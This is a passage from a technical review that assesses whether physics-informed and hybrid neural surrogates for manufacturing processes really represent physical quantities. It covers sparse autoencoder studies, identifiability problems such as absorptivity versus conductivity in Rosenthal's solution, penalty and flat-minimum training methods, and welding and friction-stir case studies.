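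SAE directions do not solve this problem, because they vary from one SAE to the next. The group trained three SAEs on each network and matched their directions as closely as possible, but the average cosine similarity was about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for two sets of random directions. The patterns of activity were much more stable, with each atom's activity correlating at 0.81 to 0.86 with that of a counterpart in another SAE. The directions can differ while the activity patterns agree because the activity in the last layer varied in only about three to five effective dimensions, which 512 atoms can represent in many ways. An engineer can reasonably interpret where an atom is active but should not treat its direction as a fixed part of the network.

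All 12 equations have one space dimension, all the networks share one design, and the same group wrote the predictions and tested them. An independent replication in two or three dimensions would be more convincing.

### Looking for each quantity in a layer

In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) tried to match physical quantities to layers. Their tool, GIIT, changes the weights instead of the activations. They trained one small PINN on Burgers' equation for times from 0 to 1 and examined seven quantities, including velocity, its derivatives and viscosity. The tool increased all the weights in one layer by a random percentage, averaging about 8%, and measured the effect on a quantity. After 100 rounds of comparing layers this way, the group assigned each quantity to the layer that most often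 had the largest effect on it.

They then repeated the procedure for times from 0.5 to 0.8, which lie inside the training range. Only two of the seven quantities, velocity and viscosity, kept their original layers. The network's residual was lower in this window than over the full range, although its error was higher (5.4% against 3.9%). For times from 1 to 2, beyond the training data, only velocity kept its original layer, and the error rose to 32%.

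Patkhedkar and colleagues used the same network in every window and varied only the points over which they measured the effects, yet they interpret the changed assignments as a reorganisation inside the network. The assignments were also weak. Over the full range, the winning layer for every quantity except viscosity won only 23 to 35 of the 100 rounds, compared with about 14 for each layer if all seven were equally influential. The winning layer for the velocity gradient won 23 rounds over the full range, and a different layer won with 22 in the later window. Such narrow results could change with another set of random perturbations, and the group did not repeat the test on a second network trained on Burgers' equation or on an untrained one. They also mapped six quantities in a single trained PINN for a weight on a damped spring, and three changed layer beyond its training range.

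Viscosity was matched to one layer much more clearly, with 69 wins out of 100, but strengthening that layer usually changed the solution in the opposite direction from an increase in viscosity. The group rightly concludes that a large effect does not establish a physically valid link. There was also little reason to expect such a link, because the network's only inputs are position and time and it was trained on a single value of viscosity, so it never had to learn what a different viscosity would do.

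Changing weights cannot reveal where a quantity is stored, because every layer on the way to the output affects the result. Model B of the heated bar, which calculates the change in length directly from power, illustrates this. Its formula, 0.00006 × P, can be split into two steps:

h = P / 50  
length change = 0.003 × h

Increasing the weight in either step by 10% increases the predicted length change by 10%. By this test, both steps would be equally important for thermal expansion, even though h is only a rescaled power and neither step contains the bar's temperature. Patkhedkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prove that a layer uniquely encodes a quantity.

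### Networks that learned physics from data

Networks with no equation in their loss are a useful comparison. One is Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion weights from the research group Polymathic AI, which learned from simulations of 19 kinds of physical system. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained an SAE with 22,528 features on one of its middle layers. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices.

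To choose which features to examine, they compared each one's total activity over time with enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. However, about 10% of features exceeded the significance threshold, leaving more than 2,000 candidates. The threshold came from shuffling enstrophy over time, so any feature that merely rose or fell steadily during the simulation could pass.

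All ten top features marked similar parts of the flow early in two simulations with different viscosities, but the similarity did not last as the vortices developed. In a third simulation, the features showed little coherent pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say this inconsistency could come from the limits of their tools or from the model itself, since they examined only one layer with one SAE. They also made no interventions and did not use an untrained version of Walrus as a baseline.

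SAEs have given clearer patterns in a smaller surrogate for flow past a cylinder, where vortices peel off alternately from each side. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features to select points in the flow and checked how well those points matched the regions with the strongest swirling. The match scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.55 from choosing the points with the largest overall activations. The study did not test an untrained surrogate, which might also have large activations around the cylinder and its wake.

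In a later study, *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) changed the features to try to shift the timing of the predicted vortices by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. They found pairs of features that rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair to move it forward in its cycle. This reduced the mean squared difference from the target by 26%, compared with 16% when they used the same method on principal components (the main directions of variation) and 4% on the raw activations.

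Changing features one at a time did not work. Multiplying a feature by a constant more than doubled the error, fixing it at a constant value made the error almost six times as large, and adding a constant had no effect. The vortices depend on a coordinated cycle, which these changes either disrupt or leave unchanged.

The successful rotation is better evidence of influence than a correlation, but still limited. Hu and colleagues chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final score. The target was the surrogate's own prediction shifted in time, so the test did not correct a real timing error. After the best correction, the remaining error was 99% of the typical size of the target velocity.

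### How the findings fit together

A term can be easy to recover from a whole layer even though no single weight, neuron or atom represents it, so the random-looking weights are consistent with the readable diffusion terms. In the first Burgers networks, for example, a probe on the full layer explained 85% of the variance in the size of the velocity gradient, while the best single atom, with a correlation of 0.41, explained only 17%. The shifting layers in GIIT are also consistent with the probe results, because a probe measures what an analyst can read from a layer, while GIIT measures how much the layer's weights affect an average.

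PhysSAE gives good support to one of the four claims that "physically interpretable" can stand for, namely that the hidden activations encode terms of the equation, for solutions with sharp features. The networks also had small residuals where they trained well, but training was meant to make the residuals small. None of the networks outputs a named intermediate quantity, and a probe does not supply one. An engineer can correct a probe's temperature reading, but the network's prediction will stay the same because it doesn't use the probe's output.

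Engineers can trace a defect to its cause only if the remaining claim holds, that the prediction depends on the quantity in the same way the process does. Removing atoms has not established this. Changing the inputs is a simpler test, because an input has a known physical meaning. In the wave experiment by Gao and colleagues, two neural operators that work directly on a spatial grid reproduced the correct pattern of dependence well, while two that work with basis functions, including the DeepONet, did not. The network's design therefore made a large difference, even without a physics penalty. However, the test requires a known pattern of dependence to compare against, and most manufacturing processes have no exact formula that provides it.

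### What has been tested on manufacturing models

No published study appears to have applied SAEs, interventions on hidden activations, or probes with null networks as controls to a surrogate for a manufacturing process. The closest equation in PhysSAE is heat conduction, where the null networks did as well as the trained ones. Much of a printed part has a similarly smooth temperature field, so a high probe score there would be weak evidence that the surrogate represents the equation's terms. The steep gradients near the molten metal would be a better test, but PhysSAE's one-dimensional heat problem had no comparable gradients.

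Tian and colleagues' claim that their wire-arc surrogate has physically meaningful internal representations is therefore untested in this sense. A probe for temperature would add little, since the model already outputs temperature, which it learns directly from simulated values. Probing the branch network for accumulated plastic strain would be more informative, because the published formula has no separate term for permanent deformation.

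A surrogate that covers many parts allows a stricter test than a PINN. PhysSAE fitted and scored each probe on points from the same solution, often neighbouring grid points. The null networks had the same advantage, so the comparison with them was fair, but a probe could succeed by matching the shape of one field. With the wire-arc surrogate, an analyst could fit the probe on some walls and score it on others. If the probe still recovered plastic strain in a wall with different printing settings, and did so better than the same probe on a network trained without the heat equation, that would be the first direct evidence that the penalty had changed what the surrogate represents.

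## When can data determine an internal physical quantity?

A probe can recover plastic strain from a surrogate only if the strain is identifiable, meaning that the surrogate's data or equations distinguish one value from another.

Some quantities are structurally non-identifiable, which means that even unlimited, noise-free data of the same kind would leave several values possible. Kon, Bruijnen and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control*, define the structural condition formally. A model F with parameters p is identifiable if

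F(x; p₁) = F(x; p₂) for every input x implies p₁ = p₂

Other quantities are practically non-identifiable. Perfect data would determine them, but the available data are too few, too noisy or too similar. Practical identifiability is a matter of degree. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) measures it by the width of each parameter's confidence interval.

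An engineer can solve a practical problem with more data or a better sensor, but a structural problem requires a different kind of measurement or an extra assumption. Solving either problem gives a unique value, which can still be wrong if the model leaves out physics, as with the unmodelled shielding gas.

### A learned term that imitates a physical one

Suppose a hybrid model predicts the force needed to move a carriage:

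y = θx + g(x)

Here y is the force, x is the acceleration, θ is the mass, and g is a neural network that stands for every force the designer could not model. If the records follow y = 3x exactly, the model can fit them with θ = 3 and g = 0, with θ = 1 and g = 2x, or even with a negative mass, θ = −5, and g = 8x. All three versions predict the same force at every acceleration, so engineers can distinguish them by weighing the carriage but not by collecting more records of force and acceleration.

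Kon and colleagues give an example with a small network whose hidden units compute max(x, 0), which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. If the training motion contains only positive values, the network can cancel any error in the physical coefficient, which they attribute to uninformative data. Negative values would rule out that solution, but two units can also form max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which equals x whatever its sign. A network with this pair can reproduce the physical term on any data, so the ambiguity comes from the model's structure.

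The product of two internal values in Tian and colleagues' wire-arc surrogate is another structural ambiguity, with multiplication in place of addition.

### Absorptivity and conductivity

The trouble can also arise without a neural network. Rosenthal's solution is a classic formula for the temperature around a heat source that moves at constant speed. For a laser on the surface of a thick part, it reads

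T − T₀ = AP / (2πkR) · e^(−V(R + ξ)/(2a))

where T₀ is the starting temperature, P is the laser power, A is the absorptivity (the fraction of the power that the metal absorbs) and k is the conductivity. R is the distance from the laser spot, ξ is the distance ahead of it along the path, V is the speed and a is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast heat spreads.

If the diffusivity is known, the temperature depends on the absorptivity A and the conductivity k only through the ratio A/k. An absorptivity of 0.4 with a conductivity of 20 W/(m·K) gives a ratio of 0.02, and so does 0.6 with 30 W/(m·K). Directly behind the laser the exponential equals 1, so with a 200 W laser both pairs predict a rise of 637 K at a distance of 1 mm. Their predictions also match everywhere else, so even perfect thermal-camera data could not distinguish them. The thin-wall version in *Two-dimensional heat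 transfer and melt flow in the laser-impact zone* (2024) contains the same two properties and has the same ambiguity.

A laboratory measurement of the conductivity would distinguish between the two pairs, as would a calorimeter measurement of the heat the part absorbs. The density and specific heat would also distinguish them, because diffusivity equals k/(ρc). With a diffusivity of 5 mm² per second, the two pairs imply volumetric heat capacities of 4 and 6 million J/(m³·K).

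In practice, modellers often settle it by assumption. *Scalable Path Level Thermal History Simulation of PBF process* (2023) takes every other material property from the literature and sets the absorptivity to 0.43, the value that best reproduces the melt pool length in one test case. This is a sensible way to calibrate a simulation, but an error in the published conductivity would also affect the absorptivity. In Rosenthal's formula, a conductivity that is 10% too high makes the fitted absorptivity 10% too high. The paper notes that 0.43 agrees with published values for the solid alloy, but those range from 0.4 to 0.9, so the agreement is a weak check.

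Emissivity, which controls how strongly a surface radiates heat, is hard to determine from melt-pool measurements. *Accurate prediction of melt pool shapes in laser powder bed fusion* (2019) found that it hardly affects temperatures close to the laser, where the peak power density was 23,300 W/mm². Steel at 3,000 K radiates at most 4.6 W/mm², so doubling the emissivity from 0.3 to 0.6 would change the heat balance there by less than 0.01%. Measurement noise would hide this effect. Measurements of the part as it cools, when radiation is one of its main heat losses, would determine emissivity much better.

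### A controller that does not need the true value

In *Multi-scale closed-loop melt pool control for LPBF via policy optimization*, Lin, Zuliani and colleagues (2026) fitted five physical parameters to a single layer of a real powder-bed print. The parameters included the absorbed fraction of laser power, the beam radius and the conductivity of the powder. The pyrometer measures the melt pool's glow in millivolts, so the group also fitted a scale and an offset to convert the model's temperatures to millivolts.

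The equations suggest that this fit could not determine the absorbed fraction. In the model, the fraction multiplies both the heat that the laser delivers and the simulated sensor reading. If the layer's temperature would barely change with the laser off, halving the fraction cuts the varying part of the reading to a quarter. The fit can then recover the original reading by making the sensor scale four times as large and adjusting the offset. Varying the laser power would not help, because the same adjustments work at any power, but calibrating the pyrometer independently would.

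The beam radius that Lin and colleagues fitted also differed from the physical one. They searched for a value between 0.4 and 0.9 mm, but their laser's focused beam had a radius of 0.04 mm.

Yet the controller tuned on this model worked on the real machine. Over layers 50 to 80, it kept the sensor reading within 6.47 mV of the 80 mV target on average, compared with 15.57 mV at constant power. An earlier controller, tuned by a standard search method, averaged 6.70 mV but went twice as far outside the recommended power range. The controller uses the change in millivolts per watt, which is the same for every matching pair of absorbed fraction and sensor scale. But an engineer could not use the fitted value to tell whether a bad batch of powder had changed the absorbed fraction.

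### A bar that does not move

Distortion is an incomplete guide to stress. Clamp a steel bar at both ends while it is free of stress, and leave it alone. Clamp another and cool it by 100 K. The second bar tries to shrink by 0.12% and the clamps prevent it, so it is under tension of about

200,000 MPa × 0.000012 per K × 100 K = 240 MPa

Neither bar shows any displacement, so a surrogate that receives only displacement cannot distinguish them, however many bars it trains on. If the engineer knows the temperature at which the bar was free of stress, measuring its current temperature is enough to tell which bar it is.

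Once a clamped steel bar deforms plastically, its current temperature is no longer enough to determine its stress. Suppose the steel yields at 250 MPa and neither hardens nor loses strength with heat. Heating the bar by 150 K would produce 360 MPa of compression if it stayed elastic, but it yields at 250 MPa, and permanent shortening offsets the rest of the thermal expansion. Cooling the bar to its starting temperature adds 360 MPa of tension, which leaves it under 110 MPa of tension at its original temperature and with no displacement.

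A force sensor in the clamp would detect this. So would releasing one end, since a 100 mm bar would shrink by 0.055 mm. Engineers could also work it out from the temperature history if the record includes the peak and they have the right yield strength. Inside a printed part, regions in tension and compression can balance each other, so the force at the clamp may reveal little. Engineers then have to drill or cut the part, or measure the spacing of its atoms by diffraction.

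The wire-arc surrogate has this difficulty with plastic strain. Its inputs include a temperature history, which is the right kind of information, but sampling it once per second can miss the temperature peaks that caused the yielding.

### Penalising the learned part

When a network can imitate a physical term, the most direct remedy is to discourage it from doing so. Kon and colleagues split the network's output into a part that the physical model could have produced and a part that it could not, and add a penalty on the first. For the carriage, the penalty is

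(Σ x·g(x))² / Σ x²

where the sums run over the training data. It is large for g = 2x and zero for g = 0, so training settles on θ = 3.

The method assumes that the physical model should explain as much of the data as it can. Suppose the real force is 2x + x³, where 2 is the true mass and x³ comes from something the designer left out. If the data cover x from −1 to 1 evenly, the best straight-line fit to x³ has slope 0.6. The penalty assigns that linear part to the physical model, so training gives θ = 2.6 and g = x³ − 0.6x. The fit is perfect and the penalty is zero, but the estimated mass is 30% too high. If someone then removes the source of the cubic force, an engineer who relies on the physical model will predict a force of 2.6x instead of 2x.

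*Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (Kon, de Vos and colleagues, 2023) applies the penalty to a machine that positions an X-ray source around a patient during surgery. A physical model covers inertia, gravity and damping, and a network learns the pull of the cable and the friction in the rollers, both of which change with the machine's position.

| | Typical error in predicted motor voltage | Typical size of network's contribution |
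|---|---|---|
| Physical model alone | 0.321 V | – |
| With network, no penalty | 0.046 V | 1.410 V |
| With network and penalty | 0.038 V | 0.325 V |

Without the penalty, the network's contribution was more than four times as large as the error it had to correct, so the physical model and the network must have partly cancelled each other out. Adding the penalty reduced the contribution to almost exactly the size of that error. The average positioning error fell from 0.095 degrees with the physical model alone to 0.020 degrees, although the largest error barely changed.

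The test did not compare the fitted parameters with true values, and the data could not have determined the mass. In the equation of motion, the gravity term depends on the mass multiplied by the offset of the centre of mass. Replacing 200 kg at 0.10 m with 400 kg at 0.05 m leaves this term unchanged. It lowers one part of the inertia by 1 kg·m², but a separate inertia parameter in the model can rise by the same amount. The penalty separates the network from the physical model, but it cannot remove an ambiguity within the physical model.

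### Flat minima

The penalty is easy to write when the model adds its physical and learned parts. Many hybrid models instead feed the output of one part into the other, and each arrangement needs its own penalty. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) proposes a method that does not depend on the arrangement. It looks for a flat minimum, a solution whose loss stays low when the network's weights change slightly.

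The carriage example shows why this might help. Suppose the network has just two weights and computes g = w₁w₂x. With θ = 3, both weights can be zero, and raising each by 0.1 changes g by only 0.01x. With θ = 1, both weights must be about 1.41, and the same change alters g by 0.29x, so the first solution is much flatter. In general, Takeishi assumes that the right physical parameter is the one that leaves the network the simplest function to learn.

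At each training step, the method temporarily moves the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then returns the weights to their original values and applies that gradient. It leaves the physical parameters out of the temporary move because a loss that stays flat when a physical parameter changes would mean the data cannot determine that parameter.

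Takeishi compared one version of the method with ordinary training and with a penalty on the size of the network's contribution. These are the typical errors in the physical parameters, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Ordinary training | Penalty on network | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, measured motion | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.00093 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
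| Pendulum, images | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
| Real wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.019 |

The penalty did better on the first two tasks, where the model adds its parts, and the flat minimum did better on the others. The model for an oscillator with a cubic force also adds its parts, but there the penalty left an error of 0.187, compared with 0.013 for the flat minimum. A likely reason is that part of the cubic force looks linear, as in the carriage example.

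Prediction accuracy was a poor indicator of parameter accuracy. In the wind tunnel, the flat-minimum method reduced parameter error by a factor of 37 compared with ordinary training, but reduced prediction error by only 4%. For the pendulum with measured motion, the penalty gave by far the most accurate parameter but by far the worst predictions.

The wind-tunnel result is encouraging because the data are real, but its "true" parameter is a reference value the dataset's makers suggested. Takeishi states that the method does not guarantee the correct value. If a real force of 2x acts on a carriage of mass 1, the flattest solution is still θ = 3.

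### Learning from groups of related systems

*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many related systems so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. The training data come in groups of samples that share the same underlying process. The model uses a few samples from a group to narrow down the unknown factors behind the learned part, and then has to account for other samples from the same group.

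For a printing process, a group might consist of tracks from one machine and one batch of powder. The method requires knowing which samples belong together and having enough different groups. In the researchers' pendulum test, the physical part of the model covered an ideal pendulum, and the network had to account for three other factors: damping, and the strength and frequency of an outside force. With three factors, their theorem requires at least seven distinct systems. The match between learned and true factors passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight.

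These are the pendulum results for two earlier methods and for meta-learning:

| | APHYNITY | Hybrid VAE | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the physical parameter | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Match with the true unmodelled factors (1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on the observed motion | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Squared error on a new motion of the same pendulum | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

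The hybrid VAE reproduced the observed motion slightly better than meta-learning, but its error on a new motion was 25 times larger. Anyone who cannot measure the true factors can instead test the model on a new motion, as the group did with videos of a real double pendulum.

Meta-learning helped much less with the named physical parameters of a simulated double pendulum, where the squared error fell only from 0.397 to 0.385. The theorem applies to the learned factors and identifies them only up to a linear mixing, so one learned number could combine damping with force. It also assumes that different factors always produce different observations. Absorptivity and conductivity in Rosenthal's formula violate that assumption, so no training method, including grouping the data, can tell them apart using temperatures alone.

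### Extra sensors and experiments

A new measurement can separate quantities without relying on a preference for simple networks. Varying the experiments can also make estimates more precise, even with the same amount of data. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto fitted a hybrid model with 33 network weights to data from a simulated oscillator. The widest confidence interval was 881% of the parameter's value when all the data came from one starting position, and 278% when the same amount of data was split between two.

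They then removed weights that were small and uncertain, which cut the widest interval to 84% without harming the predictions. This pruning assumed that the removed weights are zero, whereas the second experiment supplied information. Narrow intervals for a network's weights make it less likely that a different network would have fitted the data equally well, but they do not give the weights a physical meaning.

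The best recovery of an unmeasured physical quantity from a real machine is in *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics* (De Groote, Kikken and colleagues, 2019). The machine was a slider-crank, which turns a motor's rotation into back-and-forth motion in presses, pumps and looms. A spring pushed on the slider, but the model received only the motor's torque, angle and speed. The equations of motion covered everything except the force on the slider, which a small network computed from the slider's position and speed.

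After training on real runs, the network produced a force that followed the group's separately measured spring curve, with friction added. At the same time, the model could identify the inertia, the damping and the slider's mass from starting guesses up to 50% wrong. It could estimate the crank's length instead of the slider's mass, but not both together.

To separate the spring from the friction, the group used two networks. One received only position, since a spring's force depends on nothing else, and the other received position and speed. The second network could have learned the spring force as well, so the group penalized its output and tuned the penalty's weight by experiment. They then took the spring off the machine, collected new data and trained again. The position-only network's force fell almost to zero, while the friction pattern stayed much the same. This is strong evidence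 because the change was physical and its effect was known in advance. De Groote and colleagues warn that in more complex systems the network could take over and leave no unique solution.

### Checking the inputs before training

An engineer can sometimes tell before training a surrogate that its inputs are insufficient. *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) proposes an audit in which the engineer splits a simplified formula for the output into factors and checks which of them the inputs determine.

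They applied it to blood flow in the aorta. In a long, narrow tube, the velocity is roughly the flow rate divided by the cross-sectional area, multiplied by a profile across the tube and by the tube's direction. A surrogate that receives only the vessel's shape can find the line along which blood flows, but not the blood's speed or which way it moves along that line. Two opposite flows in the same vessel have identical inputs, so no network can predict both correctly.

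They trained the same network with four sets of inputs, on simulated flow in 46 patients' aortas and on 34 flows in straight tubes with exact solutions:

| Inputs | Average angle error, aortas | Directions reversed, aortas | Directions reversed, tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 45.7° | 16% | 33% |
| Shape and speed | 62.0° | 24% | 24% |
| Shape and direction | 3.2° | 0% | 0% |
| Shape, speed and direction | 3.9° | 0% | 0% |

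Without direction information, 16 to 33% of the local directions were reversed. Adding the exact speed did not fix this, as expected from the audit, and it made the angles in the aortas worse. Cieślak and Czyżewski attribute the worse angles to training on limited data, because extra information cannot harm an ideal predictor. A different type of network produced the same pattern.

The zeros in the table show less than they seem to, because the added direction was part of the answer. The more important test is without the direction, and there the reversals persisted, but the test set had only five aortas and the rates varied widely between runs. Cieślak and Czyżewski acknowledge that shape alone obviously cannot determine the flow. The useful part of the audit is its list of the missing components and what would supply them.

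None of this is manufacturing evidence, and the simplified formula for a tube does not apply to a printed part. But the seven steps carry over. For a surrogate that predicts temperature during laser printing, an audit might look like this:

1. List what the surrogate will receive on the factory floor, such as the laser's power setting, its speed and its path.
2. Define the output, here the temperature around the laser.
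3. Write a simplified formula for it. Rosenthal's solution will do for a steady track on a thick part.
4. Sort the factors. Speed and a known diffusivity determine how the temperature varies from place to place. Its overall level also depends on the starting temperature and on the ratio of absorptivity to conductivity, which the settings do not determine.
5. In simulation, give the surrogate each missing quantity in turn as an extra input.
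6. Check that the errors respond as the formula predicts. The true absorptivity should correct the level of the temperature, while a more detailed description of the path should not.
7. Repeat the test with another type of network and with more data, to confirm that neither removes the error.

Suppose the absorptivity is 0.4 for half of the builds and 0.6 for the other half, because the condition of the powder varies, while the conductivity is always 20 W/(m·K). The temperature 1 mm behind a 200 W laser then rises by 637 K in some builds and 955 K in others. A surrogate given only the settings minimises its squared error by predicting 796 K, which is wrong by 159 K in every build. One reliable temperature reading early in the build would remove the error.

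The simulations used in the audit must vary everything that varies in the factory. If they all use an absorptivity of 0.4, the surrogate will pass the audit and then predict 637 K for parts that reach 955 K.

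## Do models built from named physical steps explain more?

Models built from named physical steps can explain more if the later steps use only the named quantities and someone has checked those quantities against measurements. Penalizing a network for violating physical equations still lets it reach its prediction through any internal calculation. Some designs instead fix the steps. One welding model has to calculate the heat of the arc, then the melting rate, then the size of the weld, but no one reports having measured the intermediate quantities. A controlled experiment on river models also found that a learned component can make a model predict well even when its physical steps are absurd.

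### Arc welding in five steps

In gas metal arc welding, a machine feeds wire into an electric arc, which melts it into a bead along the joint. Dhalpe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *π-Net*, predict the bead's cross-sectional area from four settings: arc voltage, wire feed rate, travel speed and the distance between the torch's contact tip and the metal. The model calculates the following quantities in order:

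- Arc heat: q_arc = π₂ I U
- Heat from the wire's own resistance: q_wire = π₃ λ L I² / d²
- Total heat: q = q_arc + q_wire
- Melting rate: m = √(ρ d² v_f · π₄ q / H)
- Bead area: A = π₅ m / (ρ_liq v_t)

U is the arc voltage, I the current, L the tip distance, v_f the wire feed rate and v_t the travel speed. The wire has diameter d, resistivity λ and density ρ, melting a kilogram of it takes energy H, and ρ_liq is the density of the liquid metal. π₁ to π₅ are coefficients, not the number pi. π₁ scales the voltage, and π₂ to π₅ have no units.

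The equations come from a method that matches physical units, which does not determine their coefficients. A network called the encoder calculates the coefficients for each weld from the four settings, within limits set by the designers. The rest of the model is fixed arithmetic. Training compares the predicted area with the measured one and passes the error back through the equations to adjust the encoder.

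For example, take 1.2 mm steel wire fed at 8 metres per minute, with an arc of 25 V and 200 A. The electrical power is 5,000 W, so π₂ = 0.8 gives 4,000 W of arc heat. If the wire's own heating is negligible, π₄ = 0.3 and H = 1.3 million J/kg, the melting rate is 1.18 grams per second.

### Which steps did anyone measure?

| Quantity | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|
| Voltage, feed rate, travel speed, tip distance | The welding settings |
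| Current | Known or measured |
| Arc heat, total heat, melting rate | The equations and the learned coefficients |
| Bead area | Measurements of 60 welds |

Training compares only bead area with a measurement, and the paper reports no check of the three earlier steps, so the heat is left undetermined. With π₂ = 0.4 and π₄ = 0.6, the arc heat in the example falls to 2,000 W, but the melting rate is still 1.18 grams per second, so the predicted bead is the same. The limits on the coefficients reduce the number of possible combinations but still allow more than one.

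The coefficients are correction factors that fit the equations, "rather than independently identifiable physical quantities", as Dhalpe and colleagues write. Their earlier statement that the coefficients "capture real, bounded physical efficiencies" is inaccurate.

The melting rate would be easy to check. In a steady weld the wire melts as fast as it is fed, so the rate is the product of the wire's cross-section, feed rate and density, which in the example is also 1.18 grams per second. Checking the heat would take a calorimeter.

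The group illustrates the model's transparency with a causal chain that runs from voltage through arc heat, total heat and melting rate to bead area. But voltage is also an input to the encoder, so changing it changes the coefficients too. If the voltage rises by 10% while the current and wire feed stay the same, the chain with fixed coefficients raises the melting rate by about 5% (√1.1 ≈ 1.049). In reality, the wire still melts at the rate it is fed, so the encoder has to lower π₄ by 9% to cancel the increase. An engineer who followed only the chain would wrongly conclude that voltage controls the melting rate.

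Dhalpe and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder is still a black box and call the whole model "gray-box".

### How much accuracy the equations add

The group trained three kinds of encoder and compared each with the same type of model predicting the area directly. These are the R² values for bead area:

| Type of model | Direct, 80% of data | With equations, 80% | Direct, 50% | With equations, 50% |
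|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (LASSO) | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.821 |
| Small neural network | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| Transformer | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.679 | 0.825 |

The equations helped in every comparison, and most when data were scarce. The gain was smaller against the strongest baseline, a small neural network without equations, which had an average error of 7.39%, compared with 6.93% for the best model with equations. When trained on less data, this network lost only 0.017 in R², a smaller drop than its counterpart with equations had, although Dhalpe and colleagues write that the data-driven models degraded sharply.

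The group attributes the whole gain to the physical structure, since each pair uses the same type of network, but some of the gain may come from extra information. The equations use the current, which is not among the four inputs to the direct models. If the group measured the current for each weld, the models with equations had information that the direct models lacked.

A simpler baseline is also missing. The area of metal deposited is roughly the wire's cross-section multiplied by the feed rate and divided by the travel speed, a formula that needs neither a network nor arc heat. With a travel speed of 0.5 metres per minute, the example gives 1.13 × 8 / 0.5 = 18.1 mm². If this formula predicted the 60 welds about as well, the steps involving heat would contribute little. The formula could fall short if the measured area includes melted base metal, which depends on heat.

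### Ultrasound on the way to grain size

Friction stir processing pushes a rotating tool through solid metal, which softens the metal and refines its grains, the small crystals that affect its strength. Measuring grain size normally requires cutting up the part. *New AI Model Predicts Manufacturing Defects on the Fly* (2026) announces a model from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that predicts grain size without doing so. The model first predicts an ultrasonic test reading from data the machine already records, then predicts grain size from that reading.

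*Machine Learning Statistical Ultrasonic Non-destructive Prediction for Friction Stir Processed Metal* (Durell, Guo and García, 2026) presents the model. *Materials Characterization, Prediction and Control Project Summary Report on Data Analytics Framework* (Kappagantula, Pope and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be an earlier version. That version used a random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees, to predict the average ultrasonic voltage at positions along stainless-steel specimens. Tool temperature and spindle torque were the most important inputs, and the average error was about 4%.

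That figure comes from an easy test. The group trained on about three quarters of the positions on each specimen and tested on the rest, so every test point had close neighbours in the training data. The group notes that an application in process control would benefit from holding out whole specimens. The prediction intervals were also too wide for low-voltage processing conditions and too narrow for high-voltage ones.

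The second step is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of voltage and grain size. The group fitted it to all 29 specimens, using one grain size from each. They report prediction intervals for grain size but no error on unseen specimens, so the 4% doesn't measure how well the model predicts grain size.

The ultrasonic reading indicates grain size but does not cause it. Sound scatters at grain boundaries, and larger grains generally scatter more of it. PNNL's *Materials Characterization, Prediction, and Control Project* (2026) describes how researchers measure the scattered sound and use a calibration curve to deduce the grain size. In the steel, the process determines the grain size, which determines the reading, but the model predicts the reading from the process and then the grain size from the reading. If a technician turned up the ultrasonic amplifier, the model's second step would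 give a different grain size for the same steel.

A predicted reading also contains less information than a real one. If a supplier delivered steel with an unusual grain structure, a real ultrasonic test might reveal the difference. The predicted reading depends only on the machine's data, so it would reveal the difference only if the steel also changed something the machine records, such as torque.

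The intermediate step is still useful because an inspector can check it without destroying the part. But Kappagantula and colleagues call predicting grain size in two steps "undesirable" because each step adds error, and they recommend predicting it directly once there are enough measurements.

The developers present the model as a way to earn trust. Durell told PNNL that the team "didn't use a black box model" and could see which parameters it was tracking at every step. Donald Todd, a nuclear engineer and coauthor, said that such models make it easier for engineers in high-stakes industries to believe the results, and that factories rarely adopt AI without measures of trust. Their view fits the reports of operators switching off controllers they don't understand, but it is the developers' opinion, not the result of a test with users. The 2024 account was more cautious, describing the results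 as "more appropriate for prediction rather than interpretation" because the process readings were so strongly correlated.

### A learned part small enough to plot

The same project produced a model whose intermediate step is closer to a cause. It predicts the temperature of the friction stir tool as the tool sinks into the metal:

C dT/dt = η(T, P) · P − h (T − T_air)

P is the machine's power, C is the heat needed to warm the tool region by one degree, and h is the rate of heat loss per degree. A small network computes η, the share of the power that becomes heat, and its formula keeps η between 0 and 1. Because the network has only two inputs, temperature and power, an engineer can plot everything it has learned as one surface. Inspecting π-Net's encoder this way would take many plots, because it has four inputs and five outputs.

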